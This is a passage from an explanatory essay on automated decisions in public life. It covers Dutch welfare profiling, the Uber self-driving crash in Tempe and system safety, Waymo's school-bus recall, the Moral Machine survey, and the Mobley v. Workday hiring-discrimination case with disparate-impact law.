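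Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that works with government agencies, would allow profiling under strict conditions, one of which is that officials test each criterion on a random sample of people. The agency that pays Dutch student grants had used students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home to look for abuse of a grant for students living away from home. When Algorithm Audit applied its test to these criteria, it found no support for using age or type of education. Distance helped to predict abuse, but Algorithm Audit considered it unsuitable because it was closely linked to migration background.

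If Amsterdam had investigated a random sample of applicants, it would have learned how common errors were among people whom caseworkers never suspected, which was some of the information Smart Check lacked. It would also have had to investigate more people who had given no cause for suspicion.

Amnesty rightly replies that random sampling removes only one kind of bias. If the rules are harder to follow for people with irregular jobs, those people will make more mistakes even in a random sample. But Amnesty goes too far in saying that patterns in random samples should be presumed spurious unless officials meet strict scientific standards, including a tested theory of their cause. The link between irregular work and mistakes could be real even if its cause was unfair. A city that found such a link could simplify the form instead of investigating the people who struggled with it. De Zwart suggests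 a similar change of purpose, using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

European governments have reached different conclusions about such systems. A court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a Dutch national system for detecting possible welfare fraud, was unlawful. Sweden's social insurance agency shut down its fraud model after journalists found that it disproportionately flagged women and people with foreign backgrounds, and the data protection authority opened an inquiry. In January 2026, the French family benefits agency published the code of its current algorithm. Campaigners suing the agency had obtained a 2025 internal study that acknowledged discriminatory effects. The Dutch foreign ministry still uses a risk model to assess short-stay visa applications, according to Amnesty.

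Researchers still know little about how these systems work in use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes one of the few independent audits of a public system in operation. The audit followed five years of real decisions at an employment agency from beginning to end. Public registers help less than they could. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that entries in the Dutch national register are incomplete, and that many officials don't know the government's guidelines on algorithms or find them too complicated.

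The Dutch state is also still compensating victims of the childcare benefits scandal. It had aimed to offer every parent entitled to additional compensation a final settlement by the end of 2027, but the government letter *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (1848.nl, October 2026) warns that this target is under pressure. In November 2026, the court in The Hague published a ruling in a case brought by the children of one of the parents. The court held the state liable for the harm the children had suffered, according to questions to the government from van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

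## The Tempe crash and what a safe driving decision requires

Officials can reverse a wrong welfare decision and compensate the applicant, but a death in a crash is permanent. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. A human operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency.

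The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign legal blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash. Its findings are in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to the nearest crosswalk, 380 feet away, but the reservation also had a brick surface that looked like a path.

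Uber's program classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from what objects of that type usually do. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It treated "other" objects as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the program discarded the object's previous positions. The table shows how this affected its predictions about Herzberg.

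| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
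| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The program planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact it could no longer do so, and it registered an emergency for the first time. It then delayed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gradually. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked after the impact.

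Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the program time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Once it ended, the program could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, not just to make a crash less severe.

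Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. When the program registered the emergency, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres away from her. To stop in that distance, it had to slow down by about 8.4 metres per second every second. The brakes could slow it by about 9 on that road, but Uber had capped the program at 7. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the program would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap. The car would still have hit her, at roughly 30 to 35 mph. To avoid the crash under those limits, the program would have had to predict earlier that she was crossing.

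### Failures in the program and around it

The program could not predict this because Uber had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movements if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one. Each change of classification also erased the evidence that she was moving sideways.

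Uber knew that people cross roads this way. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones. Arizona law requires pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk to give way to cars, but it also requires drivers to take care not to hit pedestrians anywhere. Uber's design took more account of the pedestrian's duty than the driver's.

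After the crash, programmers added the missing knowledge. The new version kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new program identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes fixed this failure, but Uber already knew what had to be fixed when it made them.

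Other failures lay outside the program. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its program was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. When Uber resumed testing, it changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

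The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB considered probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

About five months earlier, Uber had made such inattention more dangerous by cutting the operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Its self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and Arizona had not asked to review its testing.

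The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, the state's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross as contributing factors. Blood tests suggested that methamphetamine had impaired Herzberg's judgment. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

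### Safety as a property of the whole system

A better program, Volvo's braking or an attentive operator would probably have prevented Herzberg's death on its own. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped found the field of system safety, argues that accidents in complex systems usually have several interacting causes like these. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her lessons to AI.

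One lesson is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A part is reliable if it consistently does what its designers specified. In Tempe, the driving system reported no sensor or system failures, and the delay lasted one second, as Uber intended, but the specification was dangerous. A system can also be safe even if some of its parts are unreliable. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of aviation weather forecasts, which are sometimes wrong, but pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

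Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. In Tempe, the hazard was a car moving at 44 mph with nothing ready to stop it if someone crossed its path. The car had probably been in that state many times without hurting anyone, so a company that only counts crashes would miss the hazard.

On this approach, designers first decide what the whole system must never do, then work out what each part has to do to prevent it. Suppose the requirement is that the car never approaches a visible person too fast to stop. The program then has to keep track of people however it classifies them, and the brakes have to respond in time. If the company relies on an operator, it has to make sure she is watching. If the system can't do all this at 45 mph, the car has to drive more slowly. Uber tested at no more than 25 mph when it returned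 to public roads in December 2018.

Leveson also argues that operators' mistakes result from the environment they work in. The NTSB cites extensive research showing that people are bad at monitoring automated systems, especially ones that rarely fail. Uber's operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber therefore had good reason not to make one person's attention the last safeguard, though this doesn't excuse the operator for watching television.

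Dobbe applies the same reasoning to governments. In an interview with TU Delft, he says an algorithm's safety depends partly on whether citizens can object and obtain compensation. Narayanan similarly considers fairness a property of institutions.

System safety is more useful for finding hazards than for deciding how much risk to accept. Dobbe recommends firm constraints because low probabilities can hide dangerous situations, but almost no constraint on a moving car can be absolute. If a child runs out from behind a van three metres ahead, even a careful driver may hit them. The only way to remove that risk is to keep the car parked, so someone has to decide how much of it is acceptable.

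### Why "safe" is vague

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone can't settle this decision. It compares the word "safe" to the word "heap". If you remove grains of sand from a heap one at a time, it eventually stops being a heap, but it is hard to say which grain makes the difference. Similarly, passing a cyclist with two metres to spare is safe and passing with two centimetres to spare isn't, but there is no obvious distance at which passing becomes unsafe.

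They discuss three philosophical accounts of such words and connect each with a way of designing AI:

- **An unknown boundary.** There is an exact safe distance, but we don't know what it is. Designers should learn more about people's preferences, for instance by observing their behaviour.
- **No correct boundary.** The cyclist's peace of mind and the passenger's time are too different to measure on one scale. Any formula favours some people's values, and those who lose out may reasonably reject the system.
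- **A boundary set by agreement.** "Safe" means whatever a community uses it to mean, so different communities can draw the line in different places. Designers should write definitions and standards for each setting.

Dobbe and colleagues consider all three responses incomplete. Observing people may be impractical or intrusive, rejecting a system doesn't produce a better one, and a standard can hide disagreement among the people it covers. They conclude that developers need to keep consulting the people a system affects and let their objections change its design.

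Uber's worry about false alarms, which led it to delay braking, is a better example of vagueness than Herzberg's death, because driving into a visible pedestrian at 39 mph is clearly unsafe. Needless emergency stops can hurt passengers or cause the car behind to crash. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's cars had in self-driving mode before Tempe, another vehicle hit Uber's car from behind in 25, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed hard braking.

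By the usual threshold formula, if hitting a pedestrian is 999 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of a collision is above 0.1%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. As with detaining defendants, data can't determine how many times worse one error is than the other.

Safe driving may still be programmable, even though "safe" is vague. Legislators face the same vagueness when they set speed limits. Nothing makes 45 mph safe and 46 mph unsafe, but once they choose 45, a car can obey the limit exactly.

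### The case for formal rules

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, took this approach in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, expresses common-sense driving rules mathematically. The rules include not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly, taking care where visibility is poor and giving way when others fail to.

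For the first rule, they calculate how far a car must stay behind another. Suppose both cars travel at speed *v*. The rear car takes *t* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at *c* at most. The minimum safe gap is:

gap = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *v*² ÷ 2*c*

The first three terms give the farthest the rear car could travel before stopping, and the last gives the shortest distance in which the front car could stop. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *c* = 8, the gap is about 29 metres.

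If every driver obeyed such rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. A car that followed them might still be in a crash, but it would not be to blame. This is a precise standard that engineers can test without first solving the philosophical problem of vagueness.

Designers still have to make difficult judgments when they choose the assumptions. If they assume the rear car will brake at 7 instead of 5, the gap falls to about 17 metres. A larger gap protects against more failures, but it also slows traffic and gives other drivers room to cut in. The formula also needs correct information about the road. It would not have helped Herzberg while Uber's program was treating her as a stationary object or as a vehicle in the next lane.

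The best evidence for the optimistic view is Waymo's safety record. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues found that the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities. The company described this to reporters as "twelve times fewer" such crashes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

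Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive, and its own staff made the comparison, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. It suggests that driverless cars can injure far fewer people than human drivers do before anyone agrees on an exact definition of safety.

The evidence about deaths is weaker. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so a precise comparison of death rates requires several times that distance.

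### Stopping for school buses

Waymo's cars have also broken one of the clearest rules on American roads. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations. In one, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to Michigan Public (2025).

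Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault. Waymo had programmed the cars to stop for school buses and also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include buses. A software update in August 2025 changed how the program predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

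Both rules were sensible, and they had not caused this problem before the update. Waymo corrected the program so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the new software by 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked whether the company would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its software changes were enough.

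They weren't enough to prevent further violations. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026. As a safeguard, it then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

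In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the new software was fully installed. NHTSA is reviewing 2,895 vehicles and has not yet found the fix inadequate. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

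These violations are compatible with Waymo's crash figures because the two involve different standards. Waymo points out that its cars could still detect and avoid children as they passed the buses. Five human drivers also passed the bus in the January incident, so Waymo could break this law and still be safer than the average driver. But the law requires drivers to stop even when they think the road is clear, which gives children and bus drivers a rule they can rely on. A car that breaks it weakens that protection even if nobody gets hurt.

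Waymo has accepted limits on its cars in other situations. In 2026 it recalled software that could let cars drive into flooded roads, and restricted where they could go in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA. It also restricted motorway driving after finding that cars could enter closed construction zones, according to a separate NHTSA notice. Leveson would recognise both restrictions as constraints on the whole system, as keeping cars away from school buses for a few hours a day would have been.

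### Asking the public whom to save

Engineers could also try to settle disputed driving decisions by asking the public. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues described in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another.

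Each visitor saw 13 such dilemmas. The groups varied at random in nine ways, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate how much each factor affected visitors' choices. They collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young people's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than old people's. Visitors also tended to spare people crossing legally. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

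The website's visitors chose to take part, and many were young men, so the results don't represent the world's population. The questions would be a problem even with a representative sample, because the website made people choose between groups and usually gave them no way to say that a person's status or sex shouldn't matter. When Bigman and Gray offered that option in a later study, published in 2020, most people chose it.

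Even a unanimous vote would not prove that a choice was right. If a survey found that most people favoured saving the rich, a government would have good reason to ignore it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by personal characteristics such as age or sex. Awad and colleagues reasonably think regulators should know what the public believes, partly because people may reject cars whose rules they find offensive. They don't argue that regulators must follow the majority.

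The dilemmas also describe a car that can identify everyone and predict exactly what will happen to them. Uber's program couldn't identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, let alone estimate her age or status. It didn't have to choose whom to save, because braking earlier would have saved her without endangering another pedestrian. If Uber had programmed the car to follow the Moral Machine's results, the only relevant preference, for sparing people who cross legally, would have counted against her because she was crossing illegally.

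## Hiring software and what discrimination law asks for

Employers have had legal rules about fair treatment since the 1960s, whereas carmakers largely decide for themselves how much risk their cars may impose on pedestrians. Someone who wants to program a fair hiring decision can therefore at least look up what the law requires. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco, is the best-known attempt to apply that law to software.

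### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and years of experience in IT support and customer service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. Since 2017, he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and he was rejected every time. One of the jobs had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for that company. The rejection for another job arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

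In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. Proskauer (2024) explains that she thought one man's experience was too little to show a broad disparity and that it was unclear whose use of the software he was objecting to. He added more detail, and in July 2024 she let most of the case proceed.

Workday had argued that it only sells software. Lin answered that a company can be liable as an employer's "agent" if the employer has handed it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants. By contrast, she said, a spreadsheet maker takes no part in the decision when an employer sorts its applicants by date of birth and deletes everyone over 40. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer wouldn't know, so if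 the vendor weren't liable, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday itself meant to discriminate, because Mobley had alleged no facts showing intent. The remaining claim was disparate impact, that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others.

In May 2025 Lin allowed people over 40 to join Mobley's age claim as a group. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Two months later Lin added applicants scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday,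 Inc.*

Both sides won rulings in 2026. In March, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims about age. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers this unsurprising because courts had heard such cases for years. In June, Lin let claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she also allowed a claim that the software treats signs of illness, such as medical leave, as reasons to screen people out. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs didn't have permission to add it. In the latest ruling, on 6 July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question,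 according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### What nobody has proved

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. When judges decide whether to dismiss a case, they assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and Lin applied a similarly low standard in her 2025 order. Workday denies the allegations. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools look only at qualifications, that they aren't trained to use or identify traits such as race or age, and that its customers control hiring.

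A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, gives the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be less than 1 in 2,000. But if Mobley applied for competitive jobs that made offers to 2% of applicants, the probability would be about 13%, whatever software the employers used.

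In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent whole classes of applicants. Workday opposed this in November and asked her to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings, in which Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't.

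If that comparison is right, it is a good answer to an argument based on rejections alone. It doesn't show that the software is free of age bias, because most applications fail everywhere, and a tool that cut older people's chances from 8% to 6% would produce almost the same number of rejections. Detecting such an effect would require comparing the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and their expert gave no opinion about causes.

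Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. On 9 March 2027 Lin will hear arguments about the group claims.

### The people an employer never hired

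Candidate Skills Match measures only whether an application mentions the skills an employer asked for. To predict who would be a good employee, an employer needs a measure of job performance, which it has only for people it has already hired. Rejected applicants have no performance reviews, just as there is no record of whether a jailed defendant would have been rearrested if released.

Amazon's attempt to automate résumé screening shows how poor a guide past hiring can be. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* describes a program trained on ten years of Amazon's hiring data, in which most people were men. It learned to favour men and marked down applicants from all-women colleges. Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, reported that the program also penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers neutralised those terms but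 couldn't be sure that the program wouldn't learn to penalise others, and Amazon abandoned it. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The plaintiffs similarly allege that one of Workday's tools is trained only on a company's current employees, and so favors applicants who resemble them. Workday disputes this.

Training a program to predict performance reviews would be better than training it to predict past hiring decisions, but reviews reflect managers' prejudices and cover only people who were hired. Suppose an employer has hired five graduates of a particular college and one did badly. The recorded failure rate is 20%, but with only five people, the true rate could be from about 1% to 72%. A program that treats 20% as the true rate may stop recommending graduates of that college, and the employer will then never learn whether the program was right.

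Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a possible solution, a résumé screener that gives extra credit to applicants about whom there is little data, so that the employer interviews some of them and learns more. Using records from a large company, they estimated that this screener would choose a more diverse group of candidates than the company's recruiters had, and that those candidates would be more likely to be hired. An ordinary predictive model also raised the hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The result is encouraging, but it relies on the hiring judgments of the same company's interviewers and doesn't show who would have done the job well.

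### Three questions for an employer

A court can decide a disparate-impact claim without knowing who the best applicant was. The US Supreme Court established this approach in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a North Carolina power company that required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the rule were doing the same jobs well without diplomas, so the company couldn't show that the work required one.

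Congress wrote the approach into the main federal law on employment discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. A court works through three questions in order:

1. Does a particular practice cause a significant disparity between groups? The applicant has to prove this.
2. Is the practice related to the job and consistent with business necessity? The employer has to prove this.
3. Is there another practice that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, and has the employer refused to adopt it? The burden returns to the applicant.

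A separate statute covers age discrimination and gives employers an easier defence. An employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the Supreme Court held in 2005 that this test doesn't involve looking for alternatives. A court could therefore reach the third question, about alternatives, on Mobley's race claim but not on the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

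For the first question, federal agencies adopted a numerical guide, the four-fifths rule, in 1978. Suppose an employer interviews 60 of 100 men who apply and 45 of 100 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. Because this is below 0.8, the agencies would generally have treated it as evidence of adverse impact. If the employer had interviewed 48 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

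It is tempting to program this as a constraint, since it needs only two counts per group. But the agencies themselves allowed exceptions in both directions, and it is easy to see why:

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Why the ratio misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 65% of the time |
| 25,000 of 50,000 | 21,000 of 50,000 | 0.84 | Chance can't explain a gap of 4,000 women |
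| 98 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.82 | Women are ten times as likely to be rejected |

Courts also consider whether a gap in selection rates between groups is statistically significant and how much it matters in practice. They look at separate stages of hiring too. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a written test at about 68% of the rate of white candidates, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates overall. The Supreme Court held that the overall result didn't excuse the test, because the law protects the individuals who failed it. An employer whose screening tool is biased against a group therefore can't make up for it by favouring that group at the interview.

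Statistical models tend to do well on the second question. Barocas and Selbst argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that if a court accepts a model's target as relevant to the job, an accurate model will probably count as a business necessity, because it is designed to find whatever predicts that target. A diploma requirement like Duke Power's would fail, but a model that learned the same pattern from employees' performance reviews might pass. The outcome will therefore often depend on the third question.

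### Choosing among equally good models

Developers rarely find a single best model. They can vary the training data, the inputs or just the random numbers that start the training, and end up with many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of each would do it well:

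| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 50, of whom 36 would do well | 42, of whom 32 would do well |
| Women selected | 30, of whom 26 would do well | 38, of whom 30 would do well |
| Women's selection rate ÷ men's | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Correct decisions | 164 of 200 | 164 of 200 |

The first model fails the four-fifths rule and the second passes easily, but each selects 80 people, 62 of whom would do well, so an employer that cares only about performance has no reason to prefer the first. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, conclude that an alternative with less disparity will nearly always exist, and that companies should have a legal duty to look for one before they use a model.

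There is a strong case for requiring companies to search for alternative models, because rejected applicants can't. Applicants would need the training data, the computing power and the details of the existing model, and Mobley's lawyers couldn't even get Workday's bias tests. A developer can compare a few hundred models for very little money.

It is less clear how much such searches will find. In the hospital data that Watson-Daniels and colleagues used, switching between equally good models for the same target affected only about 2% of patients. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) add in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a model that looks fairer on old data may not be fairer for new applicants, so a court would still have to ask whether the company's search was reasonable. It is also hard to tell whether two hiring models are equally accurate, because nobody knows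 how many of the rejected applicants would have done well.

Employers also worry that choosing a model for its effect on women or Black applicants is itself discrimination. The 1991 law forbids them to adjust test scores or set different cutoffs by race or sex, so the separate thresholds that some writers proposed for COMPAS would be illegal in hiring. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few minority candidates had passed. But those firefighters had studied for the exam and knew their results, whereas a developer who compares models before anyone applies takes nothing away from a particular person. The chosen model can then apply the same rule to every applicant. Nobody can be sure how far today's Supreme Court would accept that distinction.

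### The argument about tests

American psychologists had a very similar argument about employment and college-entrance tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) reviewed it in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* and found that the psychologists had proposed close equivalents of many of the criteria computer scientists rediscovered after the dispute over COMPAS.

Anne Cleary proposed in the 1960s that a test is biased if it consistently predicts too high or too low for one group. She compared the grades of Black and white students at three colleges with the grades their entrance tests predicted. At two of the colleges she found no significant difference, and at the third the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. By her definition, the test was not biased against Black students at any of the three colleges.

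Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could meet Cleary's standard and still shut out too many capable people from the lower-scoring group. Suppose that people with high scores have a 70% chance of doing a job well and people with low scores have a 20% chance, whichever group they belong to. Group A has 80 high scorers and 20 low scorers, so 60 of its members would do well. Group B has 40 high scorers and 60 low scorers, so 40 would do well. An employer that hires all the high scorers takes 80 people from group A, or four for every three who would do well, but only 40 from group B, or one for every one who would do well. Thorndike wanted these ratios to match, so the employer would have to hire about 53 people from group B, including about 13 with low scores.

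Richard Darlington expressed the disagreement algebraically in the same year, 45 years before Kleinberg and colleagues proved their theorem about risk scores. Let *r* be the correlation between test scores and job performance, and *g* the correlation between group membership and job performance. The four definitions of fairness he compared allow correlations of *g*/*r*, *g*, *g* × *r* and 0 between group membership and test scores. If *r* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.2, these are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first is Cleary's definition and the second is close to Thorndike's. All four agree only if *g* is 0, meaning that job performance doesn't vary with group.

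Darlington thought psychologists should stop looking for the right definition of fairness. He proposed that an employer instead state how much predicted performance it would give up to hire more people from a disadvantaged group, then choose the applicants who best fit that policy. This has the advantage of honesty, but few employers would want to publish the number, and doing so would expose them to lawsuits under present American law.

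Researchers proposed more criteria without reaching agreement. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that researchers lost interest in the second half of the 1970s, when the definitions had become detached from what the public and the courts needed. The federal guidelines of 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule, described the fairness of selection procedures as "a developing concept". They still defined a test as unfair if one group gets lower scores and the difference isn't reflected in job performance, and they set out when employers should investigate this.

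### Can a program apply equality law?

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examine European Union law on indirect discrimination, which resembles the American law on disparate impact but has no four-fifths rule. In their reading of the cases, European judges decide each time which groups to compare, what counts as a disadvantage, how large it has to be and what evidence will prove it.

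The case of Nicole Seymour-Smith concerned a British rule that employees could complain of unfair dismissal only if they had worked for the same employer for two years. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The European Court of Justice said in 1999 that the gap didn't look large enough to show discrimination, but that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for many years. It left the decision to the British courts. The next year, the House of Lords found that the gap was large enough, but that the government had been justified in keeping the rule. The women's rate was 0.89 times the men's, so a program that applied the four-fifths rule would have found the gap too small and would not have considered whether the rule was justified.

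Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, because it lets judges respond to new kinds of unfairness. They don't conclude that statistics are useless. They want companies to publish a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which asks whether a group makes up a larger share of the rejected applicants than of the successful ones, after sorting people by some relevant factor. For example:

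| | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Warehouse jobs | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| Total | 28 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

Overall, women are 60% of the rejected applicants and 35% of those hired. Within each type of job there is no disparity, since women are 80% of both the rejected and the successful applicants for office work, and 20% of both for warehouse work. A judge can use a computer to calculate these percentages, but not to determine whether sorting the applicants by job is legitimate, which may depend on whether the company steered women towards the office jobs in its advertisements.

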